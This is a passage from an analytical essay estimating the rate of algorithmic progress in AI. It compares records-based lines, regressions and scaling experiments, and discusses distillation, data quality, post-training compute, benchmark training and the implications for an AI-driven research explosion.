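| Median of all lines | 70× | 16× | 13× |
| Median of the nine weighted lines | 17× | 17× | 19× |
| One common slope | 19× | 16× | 12× |

In the main version, the 45-point line has only about 1% of the weight in the common slope, compared with 12% in Scher's weighted mean. But three long lines, all starting with GPT-4, together have 84% of the weight. If the estimate of GPT-4's compute were too high by a factor of three, the common rate would fall from 16× to about 12× a year. The calculation also assumes that progress is equally fast at every capability level.

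An analyst can avoid selecting records altogether by using every model. Ho and colleagues do this in one of their checks, with a regression on all the models:

C = k log F + b(Y − Y₀)

Here C is capability, F is training compute, Y is the release date and Y₀ is the earliest release date in the data. Ho and colleagues estimate the annual reduction factor, e^(b/k), at 20×, with a 95% interval from 7× to 40×. An underestimated model has no special influence on the regression, because it is one of many. But the regression describes the average model instead of the most efficient one. Ho and colleagues also warn that compute and algorithms improved over the same years, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

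The most direct remedy for selection is to model the errors in compute. The analyst treats each figure as a noisy measurement and pulls it towards the average for comparable models. If true compute varies among those models with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimates have errors of σ, the best guess keeps this share of a model's distance from the average:

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In the imaginary world without progress, τ is zero, so every model moves to the average and the false decline disappears. If τ is 0.6 OOMs and σ is 0.3, a model keeps 80% of its distance from the average. With a "likely" estimate, whose σ is 0.6, it keeps only 50%. A model that used surprisingly little compute can therefore move the line much only if its compute figure is reliable.

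τ is hard to choose because a small dataset contains little information about how much efficiency really varies among developers. Adding random errors to the published figures and refitting the lines many times would show how sensitive the slopes are, but it would not be a substitute. The figures already contain one set of errors, and adding another would make the lowest ones look even lower.

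## Does the answer depend on which capability level is chosen?

Taking the median of many lines, or fitting them all with one slope, makes sense only if compute requirements fall equally fast at every capability level. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the measured rate is highly sensitive to the level. An old method can reach an easy level with a modest increase in compute, so a newer method can save little. At a hard level, the old method may need an enormous amount of compute, or may not succeed with any amount, so the newer method gets nearly all the credit. An analyst could then make algorithmic progress look slow or fast just by choosing the level.

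### Halving times for image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate this with halving times at five levels of top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first guess is right. AlexNet scores about 63%, and the best 2021 models trained only on ImageNet score about 87%. The last column is an extra calculation.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
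| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The halving time falls by less than a third between 60% and 84%, but in the last row, at 88%, it is less than one-eleventh of its value at 60%.

Erdil and Besiroglu don't say how they calculated these figures. They probably come from the statistical model in the same paper, because its published coefficients reproduce the first four rows closely. In that model, accuracy is the product of two factors, each between 0 and 1:

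accuracy = σ(compute term) × σ(data term), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The compute term rises with the logarithm of training compute, and the data term with the logarithm of the number of training images. Both terms also rise a little every year as methods improve. If the training set stays the size of ImageNet, the data factor caps accuracy, since the compute factor can't exceed 1. With the published coefficients, the cap in 2017 is 86.7%, and the halving times at the first four levels are 7.7, 7.4, 6.7 and 5.4 months.

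The 88% level lies above that ceiling until about 2023, so no amount of compute is enough to reach it before then. When the ceiling passes 88%, the compute requirement drops from infinite to finite, and the halving time is briefly close to zero. The figure of 0.67 months therefore probably reflects a level that has only just become reachable, rather than a rate that is likely to continue.

The ceiling rises only because the data term improves each year. The estimated improvement is 0.019 a year, but the interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089, which includes zero. If the true value is zero, the halving time is 8.1 months at every level below the ceiling, and the levels above it stay out of reach. So the table shows how the choice of level could matter, but it is weak evidence that the choice did matter for image classifiers.

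The choice of level also can't explain much of the gap between Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month halving time and the slower rate Hernandez and Brown found using AlexNet's accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest the gap arises partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, but their table has a halving time of under eight months at 60% accuracy, an even easier target.

### Two levels measured directly

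Hernandez and Brown had worried about the same problem, which is why they did their quick check at ResNet-50's level, 92.9% top-5 accuracy. They were surprised that the halving time there, 17 months, was so close to AlexNet's 16. The 17-month figure comes from a single pair of networks. EfficientNet-b1 matched ResNet-50 with ten times less compute, four years later. Those rounded numbers actually imply a halving time of about 14 months:

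48 / log₂(10) ≈ 14.4

Matching ResNet-50 took at least 18 times as much compute as matching AlexNet, because EfficientNet-b1 needed 71 passes through the training images to match ResNet-50, while the smaller EfficientNet-b0 needed only 4 to match AlexNet. However, the AlexNet comparison covers seven years and the ResNet-50 comparison only four, so a change in the pace of research could have hidden an effect of the capability level.

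It is fairer to compare the same two designs at both levels. ResNet-50 needed 118.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach AlexNet's accuracy, or 2.1 times less in its shrunken version. EfficientNet-b0 needed 6.0 × 10¹⁵. The saving at AlexNet's level was then

118.6 / (2.1 × 6.0) ≈ 9.4×

which is almost the same as the 10× at ResNet-50's level. This suggests that the newer design's advantage didn't depend much on the level, at least over this range. But the measurement is coarse. If EfficientNet-b0 had needed a fifth pass, the saving at the lower level would have been 7.5×.

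The result doesn't contradict Erdil and Besiroglu either. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy is about 76%, and the halving time in their table changes by less than a month between 70% and 80%. Results from the two levels tested can't show what happens near a ceiling, and Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that the rate might still depend heavily on the level.

### Parallel and unequal slopes

Whether the saving depends on the level comes down to the slopes of the capability–compute curves. Suppose an old recipe follows the first of these lines and a new recipe the second:

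C = k₁ log F₁ + b₁

C = k₂ log F₂ + b₂

Here F₁ and F₂ are the amounts of compute that the two recipes need to reach the same capability C. Solving each equation for log F and subtracting gives the saving:

log(F₁ / F₂) = C × (1/k₁ − 1/k₂) + b₂/k₂ − b₁/k₁

If the slopes are equal, the term with C disappears and the saving is the same at every level, as the idea of effective compute assumes. If the new recipe has the steeper slope, the saving grows as C rises. Replacing C with the old recipe's compute makes the size of the effect easier to see:

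F₁ / F₂ = constant × F₁^(1 − k₁/k₂)

For example, suppose k₁ is 0.15, k₂ is 0.20, and the two lines cross at 10²¹ FLOP. Both slopes are within the range that Ho and colleagues found for Meta's Llama models. The exponent is 1 − 0.15/0.20 = 0.25, so each tenfold increase in the old recipe's compute multiplies the saving by 10^0.25, or about 1.8.

| Capability level | Old recipe (FLOP) | New recipe (FLOP) | Saving |
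|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10²¹ | 10²¹ | none |
| 0.85 | 10²² | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 1.8× |
| 1.19 | 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²² | 3.2× |
| 1.54 | 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²³ | 5.6× |
| 1.88 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10× |

If the new recipe comes out one year after the old one, a line at a capability level of 0.85 gives a rate of 1.8× a year, and a line at 1.88 gives 10× a year. Each rate is correct at its own level, but their average would be wrong for both.

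Below the crossing point, the new recipe needs more compute than the old one, so it would never set an efficiency record there. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a possible example. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy tried a miniature Vision Transformer, a newer type of image classifier, with no more compute than a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, and it performed badly. Some methods are better at any scale, while others help only once developers can train large models.

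### LSTMs and Transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new language models to measure their slopes. The old design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading type of language model before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before, whereas a Transformer can look back at all earlier tokens directly.

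The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The researchers trained them all on the same collection of web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They measured capability by the loss, which is lower for better models, minus 1.9. They estimate that even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.9, because no model can predict text exactly.

At an adjusted loss of 3.4, the Transformer needed 7.9× less compute than the LSTM. At the harder level of 2.5, it needed 29× less. The fitted curves are

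LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × F^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × F^(−0.093)

These become straight lines like those in the derivation if C is minus the logarithm of the adjusted loss, with k₁ = 0.067 and k₂ = 0.093. The saving should then grow between the two levels by

(3.4 / 2.5)^(1/0.067 − 1/0.093) ≈ 3.6

and the measured savings differ by 29 / 7.9, or about 3.7. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

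Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale. They built a "Retro Transformer" by reversing four later changes to the design and training, such as a newer way of representing each token's position in the text. Its slope was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and the four changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.3. The benefit of switching to a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, was also about the same at every scale.

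They also identified a second change whose value depends on scale, though by calculation instead of experiment. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper showed that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the model. The two rules perform about equally well at small scales, but the newer one does better at larger scales. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it saves about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4× at 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴. For many models trained before 2022, it is unclear whether developers followed the older rule.

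Combining these results with an estimate from the literature for mixture-of-experts models gives a total saving of 3,360× over the LSTM at 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The switch to Transformers accounts for 352× and the new rule for 3.7×. Because savings multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%

This is the share of the gains that they call scale-dependent.

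The total is much less certain than the small-scale measurements. The researchers trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so their largest run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual formula. Reaching 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means extending the curves by a factor of about 65,000. If the gap between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total would fall to 485× or rise to 35,860×, even if the curves' values at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed the same. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains in every variation the researchers tried, but all the variations assume that the curves stay straight. Researchers have also put far less effort into learning to train large LSTMs than large Transformers, and poor LSTM settings at the larger sizes would exaggerate the difference in slope.

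If the slopes are right, growth in compute can look like algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth in training compute among notable models at 4.1× a year. At that pace, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by

4.1^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 1.7× a year

without anyone inventing anything. Measured against an earlier Transformer with the same slope, the advantage wouldn't grow at all. The "lines on a graph" method avoids part of this problem, because at a fixed capability level one pair of recipes always gives the same saving. But an analyst who moves to higher levels as models improve will find that the same invention saves more.

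These findings don't carry over directly to the lines for recent language models, nearly all of which are Transformers. For those lines, the choice of capability level matters if the inventions of the past few years also changed the slope. The four changes in the Retro Transformer hardly changed it, and the experiments didn't cover better data or reasoning training.

### Why the existing lines can't settle the question

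If newer recipes had steeper slopes, lines at higher levels should generally fall faster. The published lines show no such pattern. In Ho and colleagues' results, the two highest buckets have the slowest rates, and the fastest rates are near the middle. Scher's three longest lines fall more slowly at higher levels, but the line for 45 is the steepest of all. The individual lines are so noisy that they could easily hide a real effect of the level.

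Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because other things change along with the capability level. Scher's lines for higher levels start later and with models that used more compute, and many of the models on them had reasoning training. A steeper line at a high level could therefore reflect the level itself, a faster period of research or the larger scale of training.

Another way to look for the effect is to fix the amount of compute and measure how fast capability improves. If newer recipes have steeper slopes, capability should improve faster at large budgets than at small ones. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rises by 1.6 units a year at about 10²³ FLOP, by 0.1 to 0.9 at most budgets above that, and by 1.2 at the two largest, around 4 × 10²⁶. These rates don't rise steadily with compute, and the estimates at the two largest budgets use only three models each.

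If anything, slopes within model families suggest the opposite. Ho and colleagues estimate k at 0.18 for the first Llama models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. If these estimates are right, the newest recipe gains the least from extra compute, so its advantage over the older ones shrinks at higher capability levels. But each family has only four models, and the researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, which they can't explain.

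They had too few leading models with very different amounts of training compute to test whether the answer depends on scale. The best test would be to train models side by side with recipes from several years, using each recipe at several scales. Gundlach and colleagues did this in three days on eight V100 chips, but with models far smaller than those on the language-model lines.

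## What does the falling line measure: better algorithms, better data or cheaper imitation?

The slope of a line doesn't show why the counted training compute falls. A later record may be lower on the graph because the developer designed a better network, collected better training text, copied the outputs of a larger model or let the new model reason for longer before it answers.

Separate savings add on the logarithmic axis. If better data halves the compute needed and distillation cuts it by another factor of five, the total saving is 10×, or 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 OOMs. A practice affects the slope only if it became more common or more effective between the first record and the last. If developers had distilled every model on a line to the same extent, all the points would be lower but the slope would be the same.

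### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student needs much less training than it would on ordinary text, partly because the teacher can show how likely each possible next word is, not only which one came next. Distillation makes a line steeper because the teacher's compute isn't counted. So does synthetic data, which is training text that another model wrote.

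DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, is an early example. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho cites figures showing that DistilBERT preserved 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. On a graph, this appears as a 33-fold reduction in training compute. But DistilBERT couldn't exist without BERT, and training both took about 3% more compute than training BERT alone.

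An analyst could instead add a share of the teacher's training compute to each student's own. The table does this with DistilBERT's figures, setting BERT's training compute at 100. The numbers of students are invented.

| Students sharing the teacher's compute | Compute charged to each student | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | none |
| 10 | 13 | 7.7× |
| 100 | 4 | 25× |
| Teacher not counted | 3 | 33× |

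Which row applies depends on who is training the student. A developer who can use another company's model as the teacher pays only to train the student, while a developer without a teacher has to pay to train both.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run. Scher calls this exclusion unprincipled for catch-up progress, since developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones. Scher allows exceptions where a model's owner restricts access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude. Scher has the better argument for catch-up progress, but a rate that includes distilled models holds only as long as followers can learn from stronger models.

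Excluding distilled models is also hard in practice. Developers often don't say whether they used distillation, and Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled even o3, a leading model when it came out, from GPT-4.5. Many recent models have probably learned from some synthetic data, and it isn't obvious how much should disqualify a model.

When Ho and colleagues put the distilled models back, the central estimate from their statistical model fell from 6× to 5× a year. This is only weak evidence about the lines, because the statistical estimate follows the most capable models at each date, few of which are likely to be distilled, while the lines follow the models that used the least compute. Still, distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ho notes that some studies that tried to exclude it also found very fast rates.

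### Better training data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. The main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 is far more capable than Meta's older Llama 2, even though Millidge considers their designs and training set-ups practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's larger dataset included a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, which seems to have come mostly from large AI developers.

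Millidge admits that the essay contains no detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment: train old and new designs on old and new data, with the same amount of compute. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han later ran one, which they describe in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took a published model recipe and a public dataset, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data saved 12.0× in compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe saved 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, the share that comes from data is

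log(12.0) / log(12.0 × 3.7) ≈ 66%

However, the two efficiency gains overlap. Multiplying them gives 44×, but using the newest recipe and the newest data together improved efficiency by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years.

The experiment didn't cover synthetic data or text from paid experts, both of which Millidge emphasises. The balance may also be different for large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for these models because they can learn from almost everything. They also suspect that the main value of many design changes was to make very large training runs possible. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and research papers, did worse than an older collection of web pages, probably because the benchmarks cover little of what it adds.

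Ho also uses data quality to help explain a puzzle about the 10× estimate. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts and newer methods for attention and for representing word positions, but these changes hardly seem enough to explain such a large gain. Ho thinks that better data accounts for most of the gain and that inventions that help more at larger scales also played an important role, but isn't sure that these explanations account for all of it.

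The factor of a million comes from applying Ho's 10×, an estimate for recent years, to the whole period. Ho allows that progress may have sped up. At GPT-2's level of capability, the NanoGPT contest suggests a saving of around 300× between 2019 and 2026, including better data.

### Longer answers

Scher's lines use each model's score at its highest reasoning effort but count only training compute. A developer can therefore lower a model's position on the graph by training it less and having it reason for longer. This steepens any line from ordinary models to reasoning models. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the early reasoning models' gain to longer reasoning.

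Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of how much extra training compute would match a given increase in compute for answering. Ord used charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics test, 100 times more compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good results, raised it only from about 33% to 66%. By this estimate, matching the gain from 100 times more compute for answering would take 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. The figure is very rough, since OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis.

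Scher and Shah disagree about how much the omission matters. Scher thinks it matters little for judging catastrophic risks because single tasks are cheap to run, and cites a study in which AI models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah replies that running costs do matter for the hardest economically valuable tasks, and that training compute is no longer a good measure of what a capability costs.

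The cost of running a model with a given capability is also falling, by very roughly 5–10× a year according to Epoch AI. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score, at roughly a third of the cost.

Prices can also be a poor guide to the computation involved. Qwen3-30B-A3B costs about 11 times as much to run as Qwen2.5-72B because its answers are long and the price per token is similar. But it uses only about 3.3 billion parameters for each token, compared with 72 billion, so each token takes about 1/22 as many operations and the longer answers need only about half as much computation in total. This estimate leaves out the extra computation for attention over long texts. Even so, extra compute in answering doesn't seem to offset what Alibaba saved in training this model.

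### Is post-training compute still small enough to ignore?

The line is too steep if newer models have more post-training, because the compute figures leave most of it out. Scher judged that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in the dataset, with Grok 4 as an exception. This is plausible for older models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 chip-hours of post-training in a total of 2.788 million, or 0.2%. However, that total excludes the training of the company's R1 models, from which DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning.

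The share has since grown. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord points out that reinforcement learning started so small that companies could scale it up 10 or 100 times before doubling their total training compute. Some have now gone that far:

- For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the post-training budget exceeded 10% of the pre-training cost.
- For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open American model, pre-training still took most of the chip-hours, but post-training lasted about nine days and used a "non-trivial share".
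- According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), post-training this coding model took more compute than pre-training the model underneath it.
- For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open model.

Cursor is unusual because it specialises in coding and starts from models that others have already trained, but the trend probably isn't limited to such companies. Experiments with small models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggest that reinforcement learning should get a larger share of the budget as the total grows.

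The next table shows how this could affect a line with a measured rate of 16× a year. It assumes that the first model had no post-training and that the compute figure for the last model excludes all of its post-training.

| Post-training share of the last model's compute | Real compute ÷ counted compute | Corrected rate, two-year line | Corrected rate, nine-month line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.002 | 16× | 16× |
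| 9% | 1.1 | 15× | 14× |
| 50% | 2 | 11× | 6× |
| 85% | 6.7 | 6× | 1.3× |

The omission is therefore probably harmless for most of the models on Scher's lines, but it could ruin a line that ends with a model like Composer 2.5. Shares of chip-hours somewhat exaggerate the problem. In a study of research spending, Epoch AI assumes chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning and 15–35% during pre-training, so chips perform fewer operations in an hour of reinforcement learning.

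The falling line also leaves out the compute used for experiments. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Training towards the benchmarks

Developers can also raise scores by training on problems that resemble the benchmarks, so that a model reaches the required level without improving as much at other tasks. If newer models get more of this training, the line is too steep. Shah raised this objection to Scher's lines and added that test questions may leak into training data over time. Scher acknowledges that the Artificial Analysis index probably favours recent models anyway, because some of its tests require models to use software tools, which hardly anyone trained them to do two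 years earlier.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such training. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had published a score on it. They then estimated each model's capability from nine of these benchmarks, and again from ten that none of the developers had reported. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the two sets similar in difficulty. On average, the models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for set. But when they divided the benchmarks at random, about one split in five produced a difference at least that large. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, so the result isn't statistically significant.

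A difference of 0.12 units isn't trivial, though. At their average return on computation, it is worth

e^(0.12 / 0.168) ≈ 2.0 times as much compute

If the effect were real and had grown from nothing over two years, a true rate of 11× a year would look like 16×. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss an effect of that size. It also can't detect training that raises scores on both sets, such as practice with exam-style questions in general.

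Benchmark training is also hard to separate from better data, because synthetic mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as how to pass mathematics tests. Millidge expects Llama 2 still knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Ho thinks benchmark training should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates of progress, because the models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

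### How much is left for algorithms

Steven Byrnes reads these rates sceptically in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026. Apart from the Transformer with well-chosen training settings, Byrnes thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and raised the estimate from 3–5× after readers objected to an earlier version.

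Byrnes attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, including distillation. Engineers have also found ways to use more of each chip's capacity. This makes training cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of operations, and the gains are limited because utilization can't exceed 100%. Other advances, such as models that can handle images, aren't really gains in efficiency.

As a check, Byrnes splits up the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 that Karpathy reported. Byrnes guesses that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and data would affect a line based on the number of operations. Together they give 40×, or 1.7× a year over seven years. Because the factors are guesses, the split shows only that Byrnes's view can fit the total.

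Byrnes also suspects double-counting in some industry claims, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger system is harder to run. If its engineers then restore the 60%, they might call it a 1.5× algorithmic gain, even though the extra chips already count as growth in compute. Analysts who draw the lines avoid this mistake when they calculate compute from parameters and tokens. When they work from chip-hours and assume a utilisation, any error in that assumption affects the slope.

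The steep lines can still measure how fast catching up happens, but 16× a year is not a reliable estimate of how fast researchers invent better algorithms.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress helps to answer how soon a developer with less compute can build something that only the largest companies can build today. Suppose that a capability first takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a smaller developer can afford 10²⁵. The requirement has to fall 50-fold, which takes

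years = log(50) / log(annual reduction factor)

or 3.6 years at 3× a year, 1.7 years at 10× and 1.4 years at 16×. It makes no difference to this calculation whether the savings come from algorithms, data or imitation, provided that the smaller developer has access to them. This is why the catch-up rate matters for controlling dangerous capabilities. Ho gives the example of models good enough to help novices develop biological weapons. If progress is fast and easy to copy, novices could soon afford to train such models themselves.

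The lines can't directly show frontier progress, which is the improvement at a fixed amount of compute. Nobody knows how well last year's recipe would have worked with far more compute, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models, as Hernandez and Brown proposed.

Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers can distil the leaders' models and copy their methods, and they know from the start that the goal is achievable. They might also need fewer experiments, though Epoch AI has found only inconclusive evidence of that. But frontier progress could be fast too, because if extra compute brings little improvement at the frontier, even a modest advance in algorithms may be equivalent to an enormous increase in compute.

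Mertens and colleagues found evidence of a gap between the two. In their data, which cover 29 months, technical progress that spread across the industry made models 7.5 times as compute-efficient, or about 2.3× a year. The compute used to train the leading models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. They conclude that growth in compute drove most of the advance at the frontier, and that technical progress had its largest effects below it. But their dataset has no reasoning models, so it misses one of the main recent advances at the frontier.

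### What a faster rate means for AI-driven research

Frontier progress is the more relevant rate for forecasts of a "software intelligence explosion". In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software, which makes them better or more numerous researchers, who then improve the software further. Ho describes the parameter that forecasters use to judge whether this would speed up or die out. It is the returns to research, r, defined by

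efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

If r is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. The AI systems can then supply more than twice the effort, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each round of research brings a smaller gain than the one before.

Estimates of r depend on how fast efficiency improved in the past:

r = log(annual gain in efficiency) / log(annual growth in cumulative effort)

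If cumulative effort grew 4× a year, to take an invented figure, a gain of 3× a year would give an r of 0.8, and a gain of 10× would give 1.7. Ho, following Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, notes that existing estimates of r assume 3× a year. Ho writes that using 10× should raise them several-fold, but by the formula here they would roughly double, since log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1. Some published estimates are below the threshold of 1 and others are above it, so a doubling could move many of them above it.

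Ho nevertheless came to think an explosion was less likely. If past gains came partly from using a few inventions at ever larger scales, the formula overstates what research contributed, because some of the progress needed more training compute. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of compute couldn't repeat that part. They might get around the limit by improving the data. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find better training data simply by testing many alternatives. Ho still sees about a 15% chance of an acceleration as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

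Using 10× in the formula is also a problem because Ho's estimate draws partly on the catch-up lines, whose slopes include gains from copying stronger models. AI researchers working at the frontier would have no stronger model to copy, so those gains shouldn't count towards r.

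## Do other methods and later data agree?

Before researchers applied the lines method to recent language models, the usual estimate of algorithmic progress was about 3× a year, based on statistical models. The lines method gave medians of 10× and 16×. The two approaches are prone to different errors, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than agreement between two sets of lines.

### Estimates from before 2025

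Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted their equation for ImageNet accuracy to published image classifiers and found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. That is a 2.5× efficiency gain per year (1.4× to 8×).

*Algorithmic progress in language models* followed in 2024 with over 200 test results from language models of 2012 to 2023. The tests measured loss on two standard collections of text, WikiText and the Penn Treebank. The equation has the form

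loss = E + A / (N × e^(gt))^p + B / (D × e^(ht))^q

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and A, B, p and q are constants. If g and h were zero, this would be an ordinary scaling law, in which loss falls as the model and its training text grow. The two extra numbers let each parameter and each token go further as methods improve. With g at 0.5, for example, a parameter does the work of 1.65 parameters from the year before. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add:

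halving time = ln 2 / (g + h)

The estimated halving time was about eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), equivalent to 2.8× a year (1.8× to 5.3×).

Both studies predate the models on Scher's lines. The language-model study covers only pre-training, so it misses distillation and post-training, as Shah pointed out. Part of the gap between 3× and 16× therefore exists because the estimates measure different things.

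### The 2025 estimate

Ho and colleagues covered newer models and used capability scores, which do reflect post-training. Their dataset has 1,324 benchmark results for 179 models. The highest score available rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Some of that rise came from bigger training runs. Subtracting this part requires knowing k, the return on computation, which is hard to measure because compute and software improved together. If every developer's training compute had grown at exactly 4.1× a year, the figure that Gundlach and colleagues give for notable models, a k of 0.39 would mean that compute explained the whole 0.55 and algorithmic progress was zero. A k of 0.10 would fit just as well and imply algorithmic progress of about 60× a year.

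Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by taking k from Meta's Llama families, where compute varies but the recipe doesn't. This gave a central estimate of 6× a year. The following formula isn't how they present the calculation, but it comes close to their results:

annual reduction factor ≈ e^(0.55 / k) / 4.1

The numerator is the yearly growth in effective compute, and dividing by 4.1 removes the growth in actual compute.

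| Models used to estimate k | k | Growth in effective compute | Result of the formula | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 21× | 5.2× | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 16× | 3.8× | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 98× | 24× | 20× |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 26× | 6.4× | 6× |

A modest change in k or in the capability trend has a large effect on the estimate because both are in the exponent. With k fixed at 0.168, the ends of the trend's interval, 0.45 and 0.67, give 3.6× and 13× a year.

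Their regression on all models, which gave 20×, is probably the less reliable of the two because it has to separate the effects of compute and time without using model families.

 

### When developers differ in software

The most serious objection to the statistical approach comes from Parker Whitfill, who argues that developers don't all have equally good software, so true growth could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. If software quality varies with compute, the equation attributes some of the effect of one to the other.

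A short derivation shows how this can happen. Suppose that among models released at the same time, a developer with ten times as much compute has software that is 10^r times as efficient. Let s be the true slope of algorithmic progress and m the growth of training compute, both in OOMs per year. A regression of capability on compute and time then gives

measured slope = (s − r × m) / (1 + r)

If r is zero, the measured slope is correct. If r is negative, developers with less compute have better software, so extra compute looks less useful than it is. The regression then overestimates the effect of time, because it includes gains that came from larger training runs. The table again assumes that compute grows 4.1× a year.

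| Software of a developer with a tenth of the compute | r | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times less efficient | 0.2 | 3× | 2.0× |
| Equally efficient | 0 | 3× | 3× |
| 1.6 times more efficient | −0.2 | 3× | 5.6× |
| 2.5 times more efficient | −0.39 | 1.13× | 3× |

The last row is Whitfill's extreme case, where a slope nine times smaller turns 3× a year into 1.13×. A 2.5-fold difference in efficiency between developers whose budgets differ tenfold is enough to produce it. But r may not be negative. A developer short of chips has more reason to economise, while a rich one can hire more researchers and run more experiments. Both patterns are plausible, so the bias could go either way.

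This objection applies less to the Llama estimate because each model family comes from a single developer. But the estimate assumes that other developers get the same return on computation as Meta.

### Does the rival method rest on too few models?

Ho and colleagues distrust their own lines because few models qualify for inclusion in them. Scher found this reason unconvincing because their main estimate depends on even fewer models.

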